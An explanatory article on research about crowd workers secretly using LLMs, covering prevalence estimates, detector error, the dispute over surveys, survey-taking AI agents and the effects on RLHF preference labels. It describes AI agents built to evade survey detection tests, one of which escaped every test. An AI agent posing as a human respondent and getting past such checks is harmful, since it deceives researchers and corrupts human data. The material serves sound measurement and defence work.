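# Veniamin Veselovsky on AI use by crowd workers and the future of human feedback data

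## What the two studies of crowd workers measured

Crowd work is paid work split into small tasks and offered through a website. A buyer, or "requester", posts a task such as labelling photographs, transcribing a recording or filling in a questionnaire, and crowd workers do it for a few cents to a few dollars. Amazon launched the best-known marketplace, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Amazon's documentation put the marketplace's workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Prolific, a rival platform, mostly serves academic researchers.

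Amazon advertised the service for surveys, content moderation and machine learning, and stressed that buyers pay per task instead of hiring staff. Researchers buy similar work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 58 had used it to evaluate the output of AI models, 38 to train models and 35 for behavioural or cognitive studies. Many of these buyers want a human gold standard, which is a set of answers from people that they can use to judge a model or other data. AI developers also pay people to say which of two model answers is better, and use those judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

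All of this assumes that a person does the task. A worker can instead give it to a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that writes and answers in natural language. The buyer then receives machine output that passes for human data, which is called contamination. Workers have a clear motive to do this because platforms pay by the piece. Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job for years, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the pay was typically low.

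Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West tried to measure how often crowd workers use AI in their work. In 2023 all three were at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. West heads the Data Science & AI Lab there, according to his EPFL profile. Veselovsky is now a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton and Horta Ribeiro is an assistant professor there, according to their Princeton pages.

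### Mechanical Turk, June 2023

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) examined whether crowd workers on Mechanical Turk were using AI to do their tasks. The title plays on a phrase from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who once called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did the work behind what looked like a computer service.

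The task came from an experiment reported in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019). In that experiment, crowd workers shortened sixteen abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and other workers then shortened the summaries, to show what information is lost as a message passes from person to person. The 2023 rerun kept only one summarising step. Each worker was paid one dollar to read a text of around 400 words and write a summary of at least 100 words. The researchers estimated that this took four minutes, which works out at 15 dollars an hour. They chose the task partly because summarising medical prose is laborious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. They also chose it because the original experiment studied how people lose information, so it makes sense only if people write the summaries.

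Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers sent in 48 summaries. Removing duplicates left 46.

Ready-made detectors did badly on these summaries. GPTZero, a commercial one, caught only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore built their own detector by further training e5-base, a small pretrained language model, to distinguish human summaries from synthetic ones. The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the earlier experiment, which predates ChatGPT. For the synthetic examples, the researchers prompted ChatGPT with the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. This was a sensible guess at what workers were doing, because the keystroke logs recorded many of them copying the instructions.

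The classifier labeled 99% of its test texts correctly, and 97% when the test used only abstracts absent from its training data. The 99% figure is based on roughly 70 texts. More importantly, both figures measure how well the classifier separates ChatGPT's output from summaries that people wrote years earlier, under different length limits. Nobody had June 2023 summaries of known origin to test it on, so its error rate on the study's 46 summaries from that month is unknown.

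The classifier gives each summary a probability of being synthetic, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a summary counts as synthetic. At a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as synthetic. At 98%, 15 did (33%). The study's headline figure, "33 to 46%", is the range between these two estimates, not a confidence interval. The 95% confidence intervals are 31 to 61% at the lower threshold and 20 to 45% at the higher one, so the statistical uncertainty spans 20 to 61%. That range accounts for the chance involved in sampling only 46 summaries, but not for the classifier's mistakes.

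Later accounts have changed the figure. The Next Web gave it as "up to 46%" of Mechanical Turk workers, while Velutharambath and colleagues cite it as 30 to 40% of crowd workers.

Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke logs to check for LLM use without relying on the wording of the summaries. They found that workers had pasted text in 41 of the 46 summaries. At the stricter setting, the classifier labelled 15 of those 41 as synthetic and all five typed summaries as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of LLM use, since many workers had pasted in chunks of the abstract and rearranged them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, that stretch was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier had flagged 10 of the 13. The text in those 13 came from somewhere other than the abstract,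 most likely an LLM.

This is decent evidence that the classifier was detecting something real. But the five typed summaries are weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the authors take them to be, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still clear all five about a third of the time.

### How a detector's errors move the estimate

Any prevalence estimate of this kind (the estimated share of responses that workers produced with an LLM) depends on two error rates. Let *p* be the true share of LLM-written summaries and *q* the share that the detector flags. The true positive rate, TPR, is the fraction of LLM-written summaries that it catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of human ones that it flags by mistake. The flagged pile then contains both kinds:

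*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For illustration, take the looser count from Mechanical Turk, *q* = 21/46, and suppose that the detector catches 98% of LLM text but also flags 10% of human text. The true share would be (0.457 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10), or about 41%. Errors can also make the count too low. If the stricter setting never flagged human text but caught only 80% of LLM text, its count of 15 out of 46 would also imply a true share of about 41%.

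Both rates are open to doubt here. The classifier was trained only on ChatGPT's output, so a worker who used another model, or who rewrote what ChatGPT produced, might go undetected, which would make the published range too low. A worker in 2023 who wrote more fluently than the workers in the earlier experiment might be wrongly flagged, which would make the range too high. The formula also shows that false alarms matter most when few workers use LLMs. With an FPR of 10%, a detector reports 10% LLM use in a crowd that uses none.

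### Prolific, July 2023

About five weeks later, the group ran the task again on Prolific with more workers. Philip Cozzolino, David Rothschild of Microsoft and Andrew Gordon of Prolific joined as authors. A preprint by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, includes the technical appendix. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine of which West is an associate editor, published the reviewed version in March 2025, according to EPFL's record of the article.

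The first experiment put no restrictions on workers and made no mention of AI. The authors retrained the classifier on a larger set of older human summaries and on summaries from both GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT. They ran it on the work of 161 people (the preprint says 168, with identical percentages) and, according to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, turned its output into a prevalence estimate in three ways:

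- Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%.
- Averaging the probabilities, after an adjustment meant to bring them closer to the classifier's real accuracy, gave 35.2%.
- Correcting the simple count for the detector's error rates, which amounts to the formula above, gave 35.4%.

The 95% intervals together span about 26 to 43%, much narrower than on Mechanical Turk. The agreement between the three estimates is only limited reassurance, because they all start from the same classifier and the error rates used in the correction came from its training data, not from the Prolific workers. In the preprint's appendix, a rougher but more independent comparison using GPTZero put the share at 28.5%.

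According to the paste logs, only 53% of the Prolific workers had pasted anything, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of those without. If everyone who did not paste wrote the summary unaided, the false positive rate in the field was 9%, far above what the training data suggested. Putting that rate into the formula with a true positive rate of 97% lowers the 33.3% to about 28%. This is a rough estimate, and some of those workers may have retyped ChatGPT's text by hand. Still, "somewhere around 30%" describes the result better than any of the three estimates given to a decimal place.

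For the second experiment the authors randomly divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task, to see what would reduce LLM use. The design crossed three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The indirect request asked for the best human-generated response and for a summary in the worker's own words. The direct request told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and added that the researchers would be monitoring for it. As for hurdles, some workers saw the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy its text, and others found pasting disabled. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated LLM use in each group by averaging the classifier's adjusted probabilities:

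| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each cell has about 80 workers, and the 95% intervals are 8 to 14 points wide, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. Comparing LLM use in the unrestricted group with the 35.2% estimated three weeks earlier, using the same method, platform and instructions, gives a sense of the noise.

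AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when workers received a direct request together with the image. Across all nine groups, the indirect request lowered estimated use by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), while the direct request and both hurdles each had a significant effect. The experiment could not determine whether workers responded to the request or to the threat of monitoring, since the direct version contained both.

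Afterwards the authors asked workers whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account. They compared the answers with two strict heuristics. One flagged text containing the blank lines that ChatGPT's web page could leave at the end of copied text. The other flagged workers who finished faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80 could. The heuristics miss most LLM use by design, but a worker flagged by either one has almost certainly used an LLM. They flagged 31 workers, of whom 11 admitted using AI.

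With no hurdle in place, the direct request cut admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Some workers may have stopped using ChatGPT, but many seem only to have stopped admitting it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on self-reports. The researchers warn of this effect and add that disabling paste removes one of the best signs for detecting workers who still use ChatGPT. One of their heuristics depends on pasted text, so part of its fall to zero under the strictest conditions is automatic.

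### What the LLM-written summaries were like

The researchers also compared the summaries from the second experiment that the classifier labelled synthetic with those it labelled human. To measure homogeneity, or how much the responses in a set resemble one another, they scored each pair of summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. Summaries labelled synthetic averaged 45.6%, and those labelled human averaged 27.1%. The summaries labelled synthetic were also more alike on BERTScore, which compares meaning more than wording, at 91.4 against 87.4.

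This comparison is partly circular because the classifier recognises phrasing typical of ChatGPT, so the texts it flags are bound to have phrasing in common. It would also classify ChatGPT output that a worker had edited heavily as human. The 18-point gap is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the sorting method accounts for part of its size.

The synthetic summaries scored higher on quality than the human ones. In the 2019 experiment, researchers had marked the essential words in each abstract, those describing the participants, the treatment and the outcome, and found that the share kept in a summary correlated closely with human ratings of quality. Synthetic summaries kept 40.1% of these words and human ones 31.2%. This result is more robust than the one on homogeneity, because Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar difference when they sorted the summaries by self-report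 or by the strict heuristics. They also found that the direct request lowered keyword retention by 5.8% (p = 0.003). They guess that workers under suspicion avoided copying phrases from the abstract, even where copying was the best way to summarise it.

Contamination therefore mainly harms buyers who want to know how people summarise, or how much they differ. Buyers who only want good summaries lose little and may gain.

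### How far the numbers carry

All the results above come from one task, which Veselovsky and colleagues chose because LLMs are good at it. In the Mechanical Turk paper, they say they do not know how far the result extends to other tasks, though they suspect that any writing task whose instructions can be used as a prompt is at risk. In the Prolific paper, they warn that their estimates have "low temporal validity", since both the tools and people's habits were changing within months.

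Later measurements support both cautions. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an ordinary five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from outside, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using an LLM. This method, which used no text classifier, flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Neither figure is comparable with the 2023 ones, because the task and the method both differ. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, so that platform's figure may reflect a few coordinated operations more than the habits of ordinary workers. But a tenfold gap between platforms in the same summer makes it hard to give a single rate for crowd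 workers.

Xu and Malkin also retested two of the remedies. When they asked Prolific respondents to avoid AI, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero. In groups of 50, that is a drop from four people to none, which could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce LLM use, though at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used an LLM. With pasting blocked, 29.4% of the answers were useless for a different reason, because they gave only a "yes" to an open question or were entirely off the subject.

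Nobody can now rerun the original task on Mechanical Turk to settle how it changed between those two dates, because Amazon permanently shut the platform on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

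## The argument for keeping human data human, and the dispute over surveys and experiments

In the Mechanical Turk paper, Veselovsky and colleagues argue that hidden LLM use makes crowd work less valuable because the buyer loses the human gold standard and wastes money. A buyer content with a model's answer could prompt the model directly, probably for less.

The gold standard matters because researchers had already begun to use LLMs to label text and to stand in for survey respondents. They test a model by comparing its answers with people's. If some workers submit answers from the same model, the comparison is partly between the model and itself. Suppose a model agrees with real people on 70% of labels, and 30% of the supposedly human labels come from that model. Measured agreement would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%, or 79%, overstating how closely the model matches people.

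*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* adds a worry about variety. Even an LLM that gets the average opinion right may give such uniform answers that rare behaviour and preferences disappear. Simple arithmetic shows how the harm depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a fraction *p* of the answers comes from a model, then:

measured average = (1 − *p*) × human average + *p* × model average

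A model that matches the human average does not distort this figure. But if 2% of people hold a view that the model never expresses, and *p* is 30%, the view appears in only 1.4% of answers. In an experiment, if a message changes people's answers but not the model's, the measured effect shrinks by the fraction *p*, and recruiting more participants from the same pool will not correct this. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that LLMs may respond differently across experimental conditions because of patterns learned in training, so the error need not be a simple shrinkage.

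Horta Ribeiro posted in June 2023 that "one of our key sources of human data is no longer fully 'human!'", as Futurism's *Snake Eats Tail* reported. In a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, which Advisor Perspectives republished that month, Veselovsky said that "human data is hugely important" and that psychology and sociology depend on it. Veselovsky and colleagues expected the value of crowd work to shift, with workers increasingly checking models' answers instead of writing their own. Neither the paper nor these remarks predicted the end of crowd work.

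### When hidden LLM use matters

The 2025 article is more accepting of LLM use itself. It warns against equating that use with cheating, since some studies might benefit from letting workers use LLMs. It also predicts that the line between human and synthetic text will blur, and asks whether text written with a spellchecker is synthetic.

They suggest that researchers judge how much LLM use matters by asking whether the data are meant to represent human behaviour, preferences and opinions and, if so, whether the diversity of those responses matters. They argue that LLM use does the most damage when both answers are yes.

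Veselovsky and colleagues give the example of research on attitudes to climate change, which often relies on crowd workers. Earlier work had found that LLMs answering multiple-choice questions tend to give answers that match the views of liberal, wealthy people and favour environmental causes. A survey containing undisclosed LLM answers could therefore overstate public concern about the climate, and a trial of a way to change behaviour could give the wrong result. They offer this as a forecast and did not run such a survey.

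The example also shows a gap in the test. A pollster who wants only the average level of concern would answer no to the second question. But a model that is biased in one direction distorts the average too, so the test depends mostly on the first question.

Another difficulty is that the climate example concerns multiple-choice questions, while both studies measured writing. In 2023 a worker could usually tick a box faster than ask ChatGPT which one to tick. The authors expected AI use to spread anyway, because models were gaining abilities such as reading images, and many crowd workers already used plug-ins to raise their earnings. That expectation now looks right, since Rilla and colleagues describe browsers with a built-in AI agent, a program that can read a questionnaire, click through it and fill it in with little or no human help.

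Partial help from an LLM is harder to judge. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when workers may acceptably use one. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never, 61 accepted it in some circumstances and 40 accepted it where the study was about LLMs or required workers to use them. The most common circumstance was polishing grammar, which 22 people named. Even that may not be harmless, since Velutharambath and colleagues cite work in which light editing by an LLM changed a text's meaning.

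LLMs can influence human data even when no participant uses one, which Rilla and colleagues call "LLM Spillover". People may trust a partner in an online game less because they suspect it is a machine, or may avoid phrases that sound like ChatGPT. Paste logs and text classifiers cannot remove these effects. If human data had to be free of all LLM influence, there might soon be none left to collect. A more workable aim is for researchers to know how each answer was produced.

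### The platforms' objections

The companies that sell access to participants had a commercial reason to dispute the alarm, but some of their points are sound. Prolific's *LLM use in research* objects that the summarising task was designed to make AI attractive and did not resemble a typical question on the platform. This is a fair objection, which the authors concede, and it means that "a third of crowd workers" should not be quoted as a general rate. It does not affect the argument about what a buyer loses when workers do use LLMs.

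CloudResearch, which runs a rival platform called Connect, argued that clear instructions largely solve the problem. In *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, Jaffe describes a test in which the company asked three groups of Connect participants the same open-ended questions. It gave the first group no instruction about AI, told the second not to use it, and warned the third that it would reject AI-written work. Detected AI use was considerably lower than other studies had reported. The plain instruction reduced it "somewhat", and in the group warned about rejection only one person in 100 used AI.

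This is the strongest evidence for a simple remedy, but it depends on the detectors. CloudResearch used ZeroGPT, a commercial text detector, and a screening tool called Sentry, and Jaffe concedes that neither is foolproof. A worker who fears rejection has a reason to rewrite ChatGPT's text until it passes. In the Prolific experiment, too, a direct request reduced admitted use far more than it reduced the classifier's estimate. Finding one case in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

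The Prolific request, however, threatened monitoring but not the loss of pay, so CloudResearch's harsher warning may really have worked better. Testing both warnings on the same platform, with keystroke logging as well as text checks, could show whether workers had stopped using LLMs or had become better at hiding it.

### Pay, trust and blame

A different objection concerns who is responsible for workers' use of LLMs. Sherry Stanley, who worked on Mechanical Turk for more than seven years, told Olson that some buyers offered 50 cents for three paragraphs of writing. At such rates, workers have to work fast to earn a living. Veselovsky and colleagues reported that workers in the Prolific experiment who admitted using an LLM finished in 21.9% less time than the others.

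Better pay may reduce LLM use, but it is not enough on its own. Workers in the Mechanical Turk study earned about 15 dollars an hour, and LLM use was still widespread. Habit also matters. On Prolific, people who often used LLMs in daily life were considerably more likely to use one for the task.

Higher pay can even attract people who do not qualify. Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots in Disguise*, set out to interview Americans who used chatbots for their mental health, and kept hearing fluent, vague answers. After nearly 25 minutes with one man, they told him that they would pay him either way and asked him to be honest. He then admitted that he hardly used chatbots for that purpose. He explained that people like him gave ChatGPT the study's description, had it predict the questions and rehearsed the answers, and that some read them aloud from the screen. They did this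 to qualify for research that paid more than their usual work. The researchers describe this as a survival strategy more than a scam.

In this case, the truth came out because payment was guaranteed, which supports those who say that trust works better than policing. But the deception had survived a live conversation, and Rilla and colleagues recommend supervised video sessions as the strongest form of verification.

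Policing also harms honest workers. Among the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed LLM use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. They relied most on an AI-like style and unusual speed, and only five had used an automated detector. Such signs can mislead, and so can detectors. If a detector wrongly flags 9% of human text, the rate the Prolific paste logs suggest, a buyer who rejects all flagged work refuses to pay nine of every hundred honest workers. Kauffman, who was also an organiser for the workers' group Turkopticon, recalls mass rejections of finished work and suspensions by faulty algorithms on Mechanical Turk. Stanley, however, blamed "scam workers" and said that the good ones suffer for it.

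### What participants admit and researchers notice

Later surveys covered the open-ended questions that social scientists ask, rather than summaries. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their participants reported having used an LLM to help answer such questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting LLM use would not affect anyone's eligibility for later studies.

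The 34% is the share of people who had ever used an LLM for an open question, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2023 estimates. The share of answers that LLMs wrote could be much smaller. However, the Prolific experiment found that people under-report their LLM use. The survey's respondents also took many surveys, with 40% having taken seven or more in the previous 24 hours.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero provide firmer evidence on homogeneity. They compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated with LLMs. The LLM answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups in sensitive questions. The researchers knew the origin of every text, so their comparison avoids the circularity of the Prolific one. It does not show what happens when a participant edits the model's draft, but researchers studying prejudice still have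 reason to worry about a tool that makes answers more positive.

In the survey that Velutharambath and colleagues ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 researchers with experience of collecting free text from crowd workers had observed LLM use. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. These are shares of researchers who noticed LLM use, so they are weak evidence of how many workers use LLMs. People who care about the problem were also more likely to answer.

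The survey's abstract states that 93.2% of the researchers who observed LLM use (41 of 44) had anticipated it, and that "half were unsure what precautions to take". The second figure is easy to misread because it covers only the ten researchers who expected LLM use but took no precautions, about five of whom did not know what to do. The other 31 who expected it took precautions and still received LLM text. Six of the 44 left the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

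### Software that takes the whole survey

In November 2025 the dispute extended to AI agents that answer surveys by themselves. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that passed his checks for attention and for AI use. He calls the threat potentially existential in his abstract, which is reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He argues that survey researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

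Two of Veselovsky's co-authors on the Prolific study, David Rothschild and Andrew Gordon, were among Westwood's critics. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can finish a survey when someone gives it the link. To contaminate research at scale, agents would also have to open accounts, pass identity checks and build a credible history without the platform noticing. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody could check the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. The reply discloses that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it.

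The reply draws a good distinction between passing one survey and surviving on a platform, but it is weaker on people who use LLMs to help with their answers. It calls the methods for detecting and limiting this "well established and empirically validated", and cites the Prolific study as an example. But the strictest measures in that study still left an estimated 16% of workers using LLMs. Rilla and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite purpose, noting that up to 24% kept using LLMs after being asked to stop.

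Gordon also led a Prolific-funded study that looked for agents in practice. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detector had caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood declined to take part in the study, citing Prolific's financial stake and outsiders' inability to test the detector.

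Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots his team tested did better than people. This is a reasonable explanation for the responses the detector caught, but it cannot rule out competent agents that the detector missed, which would look like good participants.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supplied much of what both sides lacked. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew how often real humans fail. They kept the five tests that people almost always passed and AI agents often failed. These examined typing patterns, for example, or hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The researchers then counted everyone who failed at least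 one of the five:

| Source of responses | Number of people | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The gap between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Elsewhere, people who looked up answers or pasted text could also fail the tests, so the failure rates are upper bounds on the share of participants who were agents the tests can catch. These human failures, and Gordon's choice of participants with high approval ratings, may explain why the rates are so much higher than his.

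Sophisticated agents could still have slipped through, so the researchers asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the survey contained. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise against them, built an agent that escaped each time. However, it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid one dollar. For now, that makes fraud by such an agent unprofitable. This protection will weaken as models become cheaper, and it does not deter someone willing to lose money to sway a poll.

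Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tried to show that contamination changes results. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and those who failed the tests gave an average of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered Mechanical Turk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's. But this question almost guarantees a gap, since people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others. A question about climate policy, for example, would have better tested the 2025 article's prediction.

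The evidence so far suggests that autonomous agents are uncommon on the better-run platforms, and that Westwood's warning is more about what agents can do than what is happening now. The evidence is much less reassuring about people who consult an LLM while answering. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss these people. In a pilot on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Copying alone proves little, but one answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

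Leib Litman of CloudResearch argues that the main threat is human fraud. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he describes people who trade Mechanical Turk accounts and take surveys from abroad with little English, and so look like bots. His explanation is largely compatible with the worry about LLMs, because an LLM corrects the poor English that used to give such people away.

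### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk came out worst in each of these comparisons, but Amazon did not connect that with the platform's closure in September 2026. In its notice, which Kauffman reproduces, Amazon explains only that it regularly evaluates its services and decided to close this one "following an assessment".

TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reports a longer decline. Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon said Amazon seemed to spend less on maintaining the platform while competitors entered the market. These included Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which recruit people to train AI models. TechRadar also mentions the 2023 study, but does not present workers' use of LLMs as the cause of the closure.

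## Whether the preference labels used to train AI are still human

For RLHF, AI developers need preference labels, which are people's judgments of which model answer is better. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps:

1. **Collecting labels.** A model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the better one.
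2. **Fitting a reward model.** The developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. **Optimising.** The developer adjusts the first model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model, often with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

The usual way to fit the reward model, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

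probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means that people choose A about 90% of the time.

If a worker secretly used an LLM to choose preference labels, the LLM's choices would enter the data while the developer was collecting it. The reward model cannot distinguish the worker's own choices from those copied from ChatGPT, so it would learn a mixture of the two. Optimisation would then push the trained model partly towards the kinds of responses the worker's LLM tends to choose.

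The work can also include writing. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. Writing the summary and critique is much closer to the 2023 summarising task than rating the answers is.

### From summaries to human oversight

Casper and colleagues brought the crowd-work finding into the debate about RLHF in July 2023, a month after it appeared. Citing the Mechanical Turk paper, they wrote that knowledge workers were increasingly outsourcing work to chatbots, "defeating the purpose of human oversight". They listed this among the mistakes people make through limited time, attention or care, all of which they classed as "tractable", meaning that developers can address them without giving up RLHF. In their appendix, they called that classification "marginal"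 because nobody can eliminate human error, but they recommended better working conditions and quality checks.

The study does not support everything it is cited for. One measurement cannot show that a practice is becoming more common, and 44 people summarising medical abstracts do not represent knowledge workers. More importantly, nobody in the study chose between two model outputs, so it does not measure how often people use AI to produce preference labels.

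Workers could use LLMs more or less often for preference labels than for summaries, where the studies found a rate of about a third. A worker who wants to save effort on a simple choice can click at random, which is quicker than pasting two answers into ChatGPT. An LLM is more tempting when the answers are long or technical, or when the worker has to justify the choice in writing.

Whether the problem is tractable also depends on why workers use an LLM. Better pay and checks may help if they are bored or rushed. But some may use one because they cannot judge the answers themselves. That is closer to a problem Casper and colleagues class as fundamental, which is that people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well. This difficulty should become more common as models take on harder questions.

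### What is known about paid AI trainers

There seems to be no published estimate of how many preference labels workers copy from an LLM. The most direct evidence comes from journalism. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

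This shows that the practice exists and that employers take it seriously, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show whether the contractors copied ratings or used AI only for the written parts. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Of these signs, only speed would reveal someone who copied a rating and wrote nothing. An internal document barred reviewers from using GPTZero or any other detector because such tools are unreliable.

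A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, so even labels made by people can be worthless.

Published datasets offer little more evidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference labels, reports that its two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated, took several measures to stop annotators from using LLMs. This suggests that buyers worry about LLM use, but it does not show how well the measures worked. It is hard to find a dataset paper that cites the 2023 study as the reason for its precautions.

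Preference labels are hard to check even when workers do not use LLMs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that these labels usually have no "true label", since two people may legitimately prefer different answers. A buyer therefore cannot screen workers simply by planting questions with known answers. Text detectors do not help either, because they depend on wording, and a preference label may be a single letter that looks the same whether the worker chose it after careful reading or copied it from ChatGPT.

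### Scoring workers against their peers

A buyer can still look for patterns across many labels. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which cites the Mechanical Turk study as part of its motivation, adapts peer prediction, a technique that scores workers by how well their answers match those of others, without needing to know the right answers. Ordinary peer prediction fails when workers copy the same LLM, because their answers then agree almost perfectly. The new method therefore rewards only the agreement that an LLM's answers do not already predict.

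The buyer has an LLM label the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, a worker gains a point for giving the same answer as a peer on the same question. The worker loses a point if that answer also matches the peer's answer to another question, drawn at random from the group. The worker's score is the average over many such draws.

For example, take ten comparisons on which the buyer's LLM prefers answer A. Two careful people each choose A seven times and B three times, and they give the same answer on eight of the ten. Their answers to randomly drawn questions would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The table compares them with workers who copy an LLM:

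| Pair of workers | Match on the same question | Match on randomly drawn questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful people | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| One careful person and one who copies the buyer's LLM | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two people who copy the buyer's LLM | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two people who copy a different LLM, which prefers A on eight questions | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

The method gives copiers nothing when they use the buyer's LLM. But in the last row, the copiers outscore the careful people because they share two disagreements that the buyer's LLM does not account for.

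The method's assumptions depend on how workers cheat. Zhang, Pang and colleagues call a strategy "naive" if the worker answers some questions honestly and copies an LLM or guesses on the rest. To catch this, two careful people must agree more strongly than either two copiers or a copier and a careful person, after the buyer controls for the LLM's answers. A worker who forms an opinion and then blends it with the LLM's is harder to catch. The buyer's LLM must then account for nearly all the correlation between the copiers' answers, and between those answers and the truth.

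The researchers tested these conditions with five LLMs on two sets of human labels, one about toxic comments and one of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. The stricter conditions generally failed, but the weaker one held when the buyer and the cheaters used the same model. Without that adjustment, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

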